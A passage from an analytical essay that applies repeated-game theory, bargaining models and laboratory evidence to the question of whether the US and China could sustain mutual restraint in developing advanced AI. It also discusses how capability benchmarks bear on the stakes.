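At a 40% discount rate, the disadvantaged country would cheat just before its rival's turn to race alone, so neither side has any reason to bargain seriously. Below that rate, caring more about the future lengthens the standoff, because the better deal is worth more and a year's delay matters less.

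The response lag, by contrast, affects whether a deal will hold but not the average wait, which depends only on r. If inspections cut the lag from a year to three months, the governments in the bottom row would have a δ of 0.90 and could keep either deal. They would reach one after about 15 months on average. Faster detection therefore helps enforcement without making either side hold out longer, although it can create a bargaining problem where previously no deal would have held.

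The bargaining game has several equilibria. The table gives figures for the slowest ones, but in some others one side concedes at once. The figures also depend heavily on the assumption that only two deals are possible. Fearon grants that if the sides can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, standard bargaining theory predicts immediate agreement. If each side hides its costs, the theory makes no single prediction. Some equilibria still involve long delays, because a government can show that it suffers little without a deal only by going without one.

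Fearon's main case is the Cold War. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their first limits on strategic arms, signed in 1972, each could count the other's missiles with spy satellites. The hard questions were which missiles to count and who would give way on the numbers. In 1955, John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, had argued against settling for little because the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort" to match American arms. Trump gave a similar reason when he explained that he had not wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading". A government that expects its position to improve has a reason to hold out, even if racing harms it in the meantime.

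The evidence for the link between patience and delay is thin. Fearon could not measure leaders' discount rates, so he used how long the parties expected an agreement to last instead. Territorial disputes and civil wars, whose settlements are meant to be permanent, often last for years, while central banks quickly agree to support a currency together. These cases also differ in many other ways, including how much each side stands to lose.

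Fearon's model may also explain why Washington and Beijing are not haggling over limits yet. Governments that expect no limit to hold have no reason to bargain hard over its terms. Fearon expects them to discuss monitoring, sign something vague or not negotiate at all. The joint guardrails that Trump announced without details in November fit that description. If verification became workable, the two governments would probably start arguing about whose lead to preserve.

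### Betting on an uncertain rival

Even if the two governments had settled on parity, each would have to judge whether the other meant to keep to it. The critical discount factor leaves out this doubt because it is calculated as if each government were certain that its rival is following grim trigger.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) gives a way to compare two equilibria when players have such doubts. They call one of two strategies risk dominant if it is the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to follow either. Suppose that each government either follows grim trigger or races forever, and let q be the probability that the rival follows grim trigger.

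| | Rival follows grim trigger | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow grim trigger** | R / (1 − δ) | S + δP / (1 − δ) |
| **Race forever** | T + δP / (1 − δ) | P / (1 − δ) |

Subtract δP / (1 − δ) from every cell. Grim trigger is then the better choice if

q(R − δP) / (1 − δ) + (1 − q)S ≥ qT + (1 − q)P

Setting q to one half and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S) / (T − S)

In the base example, this threshold is (5 + 1 − 3 − 0) / 5 = 0.6. At a δ of 0.55, restraint is possible because 0.55 is above 0.5, but it is fragile because 0.55 is below 0.6. Solving the inequality for q shows that a government should hold back only if it is at least 69% sure that its rival will. At a δ of 0.75 it needs to be only 20% sure, and at 0.9 about 6%.

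Unlike the critical discount factor, this threshold includes S, because a government that has doubts about its rival receives S whenever it misjudges the rival, while a government that is certain never expects to receive it.

| Payoffs | Lowest δ at which restraint is possible | Lowest δ at which it is the safer bet |
|---|---|---|
| Base example | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Being left behind is much worse (S = −4) | 0.5 | 0.78 |
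| A lead is worth more (T = 9) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| The rival's AI would cause a disaster (P = −3, S = −4) | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Lowering S to −4 raises the second threshold as much as raising T to 9 does. At a δ of 0.7, a government with the base payoffs needs to be 27% sure that its rival will reciprocate restraint, while one that dreads being left behind (S = −4) needs to be 65% sure. Vance's fear of Americans living under Chinese AI could therefore be enough to turn a government that is unsure of Beijing against restraint.

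A government can improve its own S without the rival's consent, for instance by keeping enough chips and staff to catch up quickly if the rival cheats. The two sides can also begin with small commitments. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling recommended dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side risks much each time it trusts the other.

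### What people do in laboratories

Economists can fix the payoffs and the discount factor, δ, in an experiment, which nobody can do for governments. After each round, a computer decides with a known probability whether the same two people play again, and that probability serves as δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled the data from 15 papers that used the prisoner's dilemma. The data cover 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices. Nearly all subjects played at least seven repeated games, so the researchers could see how behaviour changed with experience.

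The table gives the share of subjects who cooperated, the equivalent of holding back, in the opening round of a game.

| Game in the sequence | Cooperation is not an equilibrium | Cooperation is an equilibrium | Cooperation is not the safer bet | Cooperation is the safer bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34% | 51% | 36% | 54% |
| 7th | 14% | 49% | 16% | 56% |
| 15th | 17% | 53% | 20% | 63% |

Experimental subjects cooperate more when cooperation is an equilibrium than when it is not, and the difference grows with practice. Yet even when it is an equilibrium, about half of experienced subjects cheat from the start. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation is an equilibrium but not the safer choice, subjects cooperate about as little as in games played only once. The two governments in the base example are in this situation when δ is between 0.5 and 0.6.

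Even when cooperation is the safer bet, how often people cooperate varies widely. Two of the experiments had a δ of 0.875. Rescaled so that R is 3 and P is 1, as in the base example, the first had a T of 3.67 and an S of 0.33, and the second had a T of 4 and an S of −6. T is nearly the same in both, but 86% of subjects in the first experiment cooperated in the opening round of the seventh game, compared with only about a third in the second. For cooperation to be the better bet, a subject needed to be about 5% sure that the partner would cooperate in the first experiment and 35% sure in the second. Across the whole data set, cooperation became common only when the required confidence was low.

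Doubt about the opponent also seems to weaken the effect of δ. Duffy and colleagues removed that doubt by having people play against robots, in a game where the critical level of δ was 0.5. Cooperation in the first round rose from 9.5% at a δ of 0.1 to 76% at 0.7, a much stronger response than in the pooled experiments between human players.

### An experiment framed as an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on a game closer to the subject. Participants were recruited online, told that they each ran a company in a technological race, and matched in pairs. In every round, each participant chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each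 later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

Participants also earned a little in each round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

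The 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group, but it didn't. Participants' appetite for risk, measured separately with a choice of gambles, also didn't predict how they raced.

The opponent's behaviour was a much stronger predictor. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were more than twice as high after the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In the fullest regressions, being further ahead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices after both players had chosen Safe, but the result was significant at the 5% level in only one of the two versions. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed and that they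 can't be sure one choice caused the next.

The prize may partly explain why Unsafe choices were so frequent. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe. Choosing Safe every time earns 59 units, 50 from the split prize and 9 from the rounds. A single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10%, even in the 90% group, and is worth about 99 units on average. In a single round, the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because two Unsafe choices pay better than two Safe ones. Over nine rounds, the risk of a setback makes mutual safety the better outcome in the 60% and 90% groups. In the 10% group, two players who always choose Unsafe average about 61 units each, slightly more than the 59 that two Safe players get.

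### From volunteers to governments

The subjects in the pooled experiments were mostly students, and those in the AI race experiment were online volunteers who could earn a few pounds. Governments differ from both groups in ways that make cooperation easier and in ways that make it harder. They have analysts, have dealt with each other for decades, and can negotiate before they choose. But they also answer to many people at home and have far more to lose if they trust the wrong rival.

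Experience may be the more important difference. The strong effects in the pooled data appeared only after subjects had played many games. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation in the opening round by about 14 percentage points in a subject's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. Washington and Beijing will develop advanced AI only once, and their practice with nuclear weapons and trade was in different games, so they may behave more like beginners.

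None of the percentages therefore applies to the two governments, but the finding that doubt about the other player matters so much may. Doubt matters even in laboratories where everyone knows the payoffs and can see every move, and governments have less information. If people who face no hidden programmes still refuse to cooperate when they stand to lose a lot from being cheated, it would be surprising if governments ignored the same risk.

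### Focal points, talk and precedent

Schelling's answer to the problem of many equilibria was that people can coordinate on a conspicuous solution, which he called a focal point, because they expect others to choose it. When he asked people where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon, although nothing in the payoffs favours Grand Central.

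A few possible limits on AI are obvious enough that both countries might settle on them. One is the rule that a human must decide on any nuclear launch, which is simple and has no natural halfway version. Biden and Xi accepted it in 2024, and it may have made the broader promise about military operations easier for Trump and Xi. A limit on the size of training runs has no obvious value. Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

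Parity is a natural focal point, but the two countries could disagree about what it means. A common ceiling would let China catch up, whereas a freeze at current levels would keep the United States ahead. Both rules are simple, and each country could call the one it prefers fair. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute. Their 1972 agreement froze missile launchers at roughly existing numbers, which left the Soviet Union with more. Congress then asked for equality in future treaties, and in 1974 the American and Soviet leaders agreed on a common ceiling.

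Talks alone may not bring the governments to the better equilibrium. In a single round, a promise doesn't change either government's best choice. In the repeated game at a δ of 0.9, it can, because a government that believes its rival's promise to follow grim trigger does best by holding back. But Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player may want the other to cooperate whatever the player itself intends to do. In the base example, a government that plans to race gets 5 if its rival holds back and 1 if it doesn't, so it would make the same promise as an honest government, and the rival couldn't tell the two apart from the promise alone.

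Statements about how a government would respond to a breach may help more. David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn reported in 2014 that credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages for getting subjects in their experiment to collude. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly said how he would respond if the other broke the promised guardrails.

Regular negotiations can also create precedents. Fearon argues that regimes, or standing international rules and meetings, make focal points more likely and more powerful. They also make failure more embarrassing, as when the press warned that deadlocked trade rounds could destroy the world trading system. But governments expect a regime to last, which gives them more reason to fight over its terms, so he thinks a stronger regime may be harder to set up. The US–China AI dialogue could therefore start with an arrangement that expires after two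 or three years. Each side would gain less by holding out for better terms, but would also have less reason to comply as the end date approached.

### Can a stricter theory choose?

Game theorists have tried to reduce the number of equilibria by adding requirements that an equilibrium must meet. One is renegotiation-proofness, which Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, and separately Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray, developed in 1989. It addresses a weakness in grim trigger, under which both countries are supposed to race forever after a breach and get 1 each, though they could agree to start again and get 3 each. If each expects the other to accept a fresh start, the threat of permanent racing does not deter a breach.

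A punishment can avoid this objection if the victim gains from carrying it out. Suppose that after a breach the cheat must hold back for one period while the victim races, and both then return to restraint. The victim gets 5 during the punishment, so it has no reason to cancel the punishment. The cheat faces the same gain of 2 and loss of 3 as under tit for tat, so without present bias the punishment deters cheating if δ is at least 0.67. This threshold is higher than grim trigger's 0.5 but not prohibitive.

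The rule would be politically hard to follow. A president whose government had secretly trained a forbidden model would have to hold back for a year while China raced ahead. The rule also does not select a single outcome. A strong version excludes permanent racing, since both governments would rather switch to restraint, but at a δ of 0.9 it still allows parity and the lopsided deals. The strong version also assumes that two governments stuck in a race can agree to leave it, which is exactly what is in doubt.

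Changing the model may not narrow the possible outcomes to one either. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms whose capabilities build up over time and find that racing and pacing are both equilibria when the risk of disaster is in a middle range.

### When expectations decide

Some theorists regard the existence of many equilibria as a finding about the world, not a defect in the theory. Roger Myerson argued in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* (2004) that when a game has several equilibria, people settle on one through shared ideas of justice, or through leaders and institutions they recognise. On this view, two rivalries with identical payoffs and discount factors can end differently because the governments formed different expectations in each.

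This gives political language a role it lacks in a model with one equilibrium. When American officials describe AI as a race that somebody must win, they may lead Beijing to expect racing even if no payoff has changed. The effect on behaviour depends on how confident Beijing was to begin with. At a δ of 0.7 in the base example, restraint is Beijing's better choice as long as it sees at least a 27% chance that Washington will hold back. A fall in that estimate from 60% to 40% therefore changes nothing, but a fall from 35% to 20% would make racing the better choice. If China feared being left behind so much that it needed 65%, it would race at all of these estimates.

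This view can explain any outcome after the fact, because an analyst can always say that the two countries expected whatever they ended up doing, whether that was restraint or racing. To test it, an analyst would need to know what each government expected of the other before it acted. The intelligence services on both sides presumably make such estimates, but neither publishes them. Laboratory researchers can ask subjects what they expect their partner to do, and can vary the payoffs to see how much confidence people need to cooperate. For the two governments, an outsider must calculate the confidence they need from assumed payoffs and infer the confidence they have from what they say and do.

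## Why fixed or smoothly growing stakes misdescribe AI

All of these calculations, including how much confidence Beijing needs in Washington, assume that the two governments face the same payoff table in every period. Such a model is called stationary. *Evolutionary games on graphs* defines the ordinary repeated game as one in which neither the available choices nor the payoffs depend on the date or on what the players did before.

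Few people expect a lead in AI to be worth the same in 2030 as in 2026. The simplest way to model this change is to multiply all four payoffs by a constant m every period, so m = 1.2 means 20% growth. But stakes can also change in ways that make restraint harder, and the data on AI do not show which way they are changing.

### When every payoff grows

If every payoff grows by the factor m, the results one period ahead count δm against the same results now, those two periods ahead count (δm)², and so on. The earlier derivation goes through with δm in place of δ, so restraint holds if

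δm ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Two governments with a δ of 0.45, below the base example's threshold of 0.5, race when stakes are fixed, because holding back is worth 5.45 and racing 5.82. If the stakes grow by 20% a period, δm is 0.54 and restraint becomes possible, because holding back is worth 6.52 and racing 6.17. Growth helps restraint because the gain from cheating comes immediately, while the losses come later, when the stakes are larger. Firms find it easier to fix prices in a growing market for the same reason.

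At a δ of 0.9, the same growth gives a δm of 1.08, so the sums become infinite and the later losses outweigh any temptation. This conclusion holds only if growth never stops.

Shrinking stakes have the opposite effect. If payoffs fall by 20% a period, governments with a δ of 0.6 have a δm of 0.48 and race. Haltiwanger and Harrington, in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, found this pattern in a model of firms over the business cycle. The gain from cheating is greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude when demand is falling, because they have less future profit to lose.

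Growth also stops helping restraint if mutual racing becomes more rewarding too. In *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, firms with little capacity earn more even during a price war when demand is high, so a rising market can weaken the punishment for cheating. Both countries might likewise grow rich from AI while racing. If T doubles to 10 and R to 6 but P quadruples to 4, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

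### When only the prize for racing alone grows

If only T rises and then stays fixed, the threshold moves closer to 1 but never reaches it. At T = 41 it is 0.95. Sufficiently patient governments could therefore sustain restraint at any fixed T. If T keeps growing, it eventually becomes too large for any pair of governments to do so.

At a δ of 0.9, restraint can hold only if T is no greater than 21. Suppose T starts at 5 and grows by 20% a period while the other payoffs stay the same. It reaches 17.9 in the seventh period from now and 21.5 in the eighth, so both governments race from the eighth period on. Both can work this out in advance. In the seventh period, a government gets 3 by holding back and 17.9 by racing, and faces a race afterwards whatever it does, so it races. The same reasoning applies to the sixth period and to each earlier one, so restraint fails even in the present, when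 T is only 5 and the stationary model would predict that restraint could easily hold.

Slower growth doesn't preserve restraint. At 10% a period, T passes 21 in the sixteenth period instead of the eighth, and restraint still unravels back to today. But if T grew to 20 and stopped, restraint could hold in every period. Today's growth rate therefore matters much less than whether T has a ceiling and how high it is.

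The unravelling argument depends on a race being the only possible outcome once joint restraint becomes impossible. But once T passes 6, two governments would do better by taking turns to race than by always holding back together, and the prospect of taking turns could support restraint beforehand. Such turn-taking is hard to imagine with AI, because the country that went first might use its lead to prevent the other from ever taking its turn.

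### When the stakes jump for a while

In Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), firms that tacitly keep prices high face demand that varies from period to period, and each firm sees the current demand before it sets its price. Current demand does not predict later demand, so a boom raises the reward for undercutting the others while the expected punishment stays the same.

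Suppose the stakes in the base example are s times their normal size in this period only. Restraint then holds if

s(T − R) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (R − P)

When δ is 0.6, this condition becomes 2s ≤ 3, so restraint fails once current stakes exceed 1.5 times later ones. A new training method might raise current stakes above that threshold if it made a lead unusually valuable for the few months before the rival copied it.

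In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms keep colluding in a boom but cut the price just enough to remove the extra temptation to cheat. Two governments could likewise loosen a limit for a while. If stakes doubled at a δ of 0.6, full restraint would fail, but a looser limit would hold if it reduced the gain from cheating by a quarter. The evidence for the theory comes from industries quite unlike AI laboratories. The earlier working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), cites railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, whose price wars came when demand was high, and cement, whose price tended to move against the business cycle.

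A boom that both governments expect can also prevent restraint in the periods before it. Suppose they know that the stakes will double for one period, that both will race in it, and that both will then go back to holding back. A government that cheats just before the boom gains 2. It loses nothing during the boom, when both race anyway, but it loses 2 in every period after it. At a δ of 0.6, those later losses are worth 1.8 today, which is less than the gain, so the government cheats and restraint fails in every earlier period too. At a δ of 0.65, they are worth 2.4, so the government holds back until the boom, which interrupts restraint for only one period.

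### When one side may win for good

If δ does not account for the chance h that AI permanently settles the contest, then δ(1 − h) must meet the threshold instead of δ. With δ at 0.6, restraint in the base example fails once h exceeds one sixth.

The limit on h is stricter if racing makes a government more likely to win. Suppose h is 10% and δ is 0.75, so δ(1 − h) is 0.675. Suppose also that winning for good is worth 80, and that being the only one to race raises a government's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Cheating for one period is then worth an extra 0.1 × 0.4 × 80 = 3.2, which raises T to an effective 8.2 and the threshold to 0.72. Restraint fails because 0.675 is below 0.72, though it would have held comfortably without the prize.

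Past racing doesn't change the current payoff table in any of these cases, though it would if capability accumulated. The cases still give conflicting answers. The table is for two governments with a δ of 0.6 and includes a 60% increase in one quantity.

| What rises by 60% | Result at δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Every payoff, and by another 60% each period | δm is 0.96, so restraint gets much easier |
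| Every payoff, once and for good | Threshold stays at 0.5, so nothing changes |
| Every payoff, in this period only | 1.6 is above the limit of 1.5, so restraint fails |
| T only, once and for good | Threshold rises to 0.71, so restraint fails |
| P only, once and for good | Threshold rises to 0.59, so restraint barely holds |

An official who hears that the stakes in AI have risen by 60% therefore can't tell whether restraint has become easier or impossible.

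### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

Some measures of AI do grow steadily. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into a Capabilities Index, which has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

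Scores on individual tests can rise much less smoothly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026) that the best model scored about 0.5% in March, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September. On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs and manages its memory. So changing only the software around a model can raise its score by 37 points.

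Averaging many tests hides jumps like these. That is fine for judging general progress, but it is a problem if one ability, such as breaking into computer networks, matters more to Washington and Beijing than all the rest.

METR tries to measure capability more meaningfully by using a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The trend is exponential, but estimates of its speed differ enough to matter a great deal two years ahead. METR (2026) reports a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 on its original set of tasks, and every 89 days on the new set for models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the original plot's doubling time at four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026),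 citing The Information, gives 3.6 months after METR's update of 20 November and says the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Doubling time | Task length two years from now, starting from one working week |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 weeks |
| 4 months | 64 weeks |
| 3.6 months | about 2 years |
| 89 days | about 6 years |

Measurement is also getting harder as the tasks get longer. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the times for the rest. The full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful. A computer cannot check the answers to tasks like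 that, so progress on them may not follow the same curve as progress on coding.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would also distort the trend.

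### One jump or a lasting acceleration

After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index puts the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it stresses that this number is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check it.

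The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could also suggest one big step with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a return to the old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) On this account, the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. In the repeated game, a single step that permanently raises every payoff leaves the threshold unchanged, while a lasting acceleration raises m. Chinese officials who can see only public models may therefore assume a different growth case than Anthropic's staff do.

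Forecasts differ even more. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now expects AI to start improving itself explosively in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Most people in the AI safety community still put the extreme risks a few years away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives before 2100. Even specialists can be surprised. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher reports that software forecasts made on 14 January for the whole of 2026 already looked much too conservative a month later.

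### Which measure tracks the stakes

Even with perfect data, an analyst would have to know how capability converts into payoffs to estimate m. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has an interval scale, on which each additional point means the same amount of improvement, just as each additional degree means the same amount of warming. Scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better.

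Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example of this when reanalyzing METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Whether the model predicts restraint can depend on the scale used to measure AI progress. If every payoff were proportional to the length of task that AI can do, a doubling every 3.6 months would make m about 10 a year. With yearly periods, even impatient governments with a δ of 0.45 could then sustain restraint against any temptation. If payoffs were instead proportional to Epoch's index, which stood at 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September, a gain of 14 points in a year would make m about 1.08. δm would then be 0.49, and the same governments would race. Neither conversion is well justified,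 because the index has no natural zero and nobody has shown that a country benefits ten times as much when AI can do tasks ten times as long.

Tests may also exaggerate what AI does in practice. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, models working at the laboratories succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while test-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools, but the gap is so wide that the adjustment hardly matters. Still, real-world performance is improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that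 some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its staff hand over.

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, thinks the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he argues that AI has no finish line and that advantage comes from using it widely. Military certification of a model can take more than a year, and Graylin says the planners of recent American operations against Iran used a 20-month-old model. If he is right, the stakes depend on how fast armies and industries adopt AI, and adoption should grow more smoothly than test scores.

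Graylin also says that the American lead has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. This affects T, because a lead is worth what the leader can do that the rival cannot. When the length of tasks AI could handle doubled every seven months, a 13-month lead meant handling tasks 3.6 times as long as the rival's. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a lead of two and a half months means handling tasks only 1.6 times as long. By this measure, the value of being ahead has fallen even though capability has grown enormously. The comparison fails if American firms privately hold much stronger models, as thezvi's commentary maintains.

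None of these measures says anything about R, so an analyst who tracked AI progress perfectly would still be missing half of the comparison.

### Working without a forecast

One reply is to replace the forecast with a range of scenarios. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. A modeller can similarly ask how far each kind of change could go before restraint fails in the base example.

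| δ | Largest T | Largest one-period boom | Largest yearly chance of a decisive win | Fastest yearly shrinkage of all payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 1.5 times | 17% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 11 | 4 times | 38% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 21 | 9 times | 44% | 44% |

The last two columns match because a chance h of the contest ending and a fall of h in every payoff have the same effect on δ. An adviser who believes that δ is about 0.8 needs to know only whether any of these limits looks likely to be crossed, not when superintelligence will arrive. But each limit assumes that nothing else changes. Restraint fails with a T of 9 and a 20% yearly chance of a decisive win, even though both are within the limits for a δ of 0.8, because the effective discount factor is then 0.64 and the threshold is 0.75.

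Ranges also become useless if they are too wide. Suppose AGI itself settles the contest and has the same chance of arriving each year. Even odds of AGI by 2050 then imply a chance of about 3% a year, and even odds within two years imply 29%. With δ at 0.6, restraint survives at 3% but fails at 29%, and informed people hold both forecasts.

The other reply is that unravelling requires a known last period. A contest with a 10% chance of ending in each period lasts ten periods on average, but the players have no known last period to reason back from. If they also discount the future by 5% a period, δ is about 0.86, which is enough for restraint even at T = 9.

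Assuming a constant chance is convenient but probably wrong, because most people who expect a decisive breakthrough expect it to become likelier each year. At a δ of 0.9, the limit is 44% a year. If both governments agreed that the chance was 10% now and would keep rising by five points a year, it would pass the limit in seven years, and restraint would unravel from there.

Governments would have to be sure of the date, though. In the base example at a δ of 0.9, a government about to reach a supposed last period gains 2 by cheating. If there is a probability q that the date will pass and restraint can continue, cheating also carries an expected loss of 18q. Holding back is therefore the better choice if q is at least 11%, or at least 67% at a δ of 0.6. The wide disagreement among forecasters may help sustain restraint, since few governments could be 89% sure of any date.

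Doubt does less to support restraint when T itself is growing. In the earlier example, T is 17.9 in the seventh period, so cheating gains 14.9. A government with a δ of 0.9 would then hold back only if it were at least 83% sure that T was about to stop growing.

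## Models in which capabilities accumulate and disaster is possible

In the models of changing stakes so far, T grows or the stakes jump whether or not anyone has raced. Some theorists answer the objection about AI's uncertain path by replacing the repeated game with a state-dependent game, in which the players' past choices change the situation they face now.

### What the payoff table leaves out

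A country that races for a year keeps the knowledge, engineers and models it gained, so its rival may stay behind even after joining the race. Racing may also increase a danger both countries share. The base example includes neither effect, since after a breach the country that cheated and its rival each get 1 in every period, and disaster never becomes more likely.

A lasting lead needs only one more symbol. Let b be what the head start adds to the cheat's payoff in each period after the breach. Cheating is then worth T + δ(P + b) / (1 − δ), and grim trigger sustains restraint if

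δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P − b)

The threshold is 0.5 at b = 0, as before, and rises to 0.67 at b = 1. At b = 2, no δ below 1 can sustain restraint, because a player that cheats gets 5 immediately and then 3 in every later period, the same as it would have got in those periods under restraint.

Now suppose that b is 2, δ is 0.9, and every period in which either country races carries a 5% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing from then on. After a country cheats, each period counts 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 times as much as the one before, so cheating is worth 5 + 3 × 0.855 / 0.145 = 22.7. Holding back is still worth 30, so the risk of disaster makes restraint possible again despite the lead.

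In reality, neither b nor the 5% would stay constant. The lead would widen while only one country raced, and the danger would probably grow as the systems improved. A state-dependent game lets both values change over time.

Such a game also lets players restrain each other without remembering who did what. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a government that considers only its present situation faces the same payoffs every round, so it races. If racing leaves a visible trace, such as a lead, the rival can respond to that. Game theorists call a strategy that depends only on the current situation a Markov strategy. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, both players use such strategies, and neither would gain by changing its own, whatever the starting situation.

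### A race past a moving safety line

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh built a game of this kind in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026). Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, which they can change at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead.

A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. No disaster can occur while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters arrive, rises or stays constant as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

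The danger comes from having advanced models, so a pause doesn't remove it until the safety threshold catches up with their capabilities. That fits July's attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents running on models OpenAI had already built.

Each firm's profit at a given moment is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance equally. Development itself costs nothing. The firms discount future profits at a rate r. In the example below, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3. The unit of time is arbitrary, and ten years gives readable numbers. Racing then raises a firm's own profit by about 20% a year, a racing rival lowers it by about 10% a year, and the firms discount the future by about 30% a year.

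### Racing only, both, or pacing only

Pacing is Fudenberg and Koh's word for restraint that keeps the frontier exactly on the safety threshold. If both firms start there and pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5, so each firm's future profits are worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of current profit.

If both race, profits grow at α − β = 1, but disaster may strike. The effective hazard λ is the constant hazard that would make the race worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising one. Racing is therefore worth 1 / (3 − 1 + λ), and pacing together is at least as good when

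λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

which is 0.5 in the example. Below that cutoff, pacing cannot last, because either firm can secure at least the value of the race by racing, whatever its rival does.

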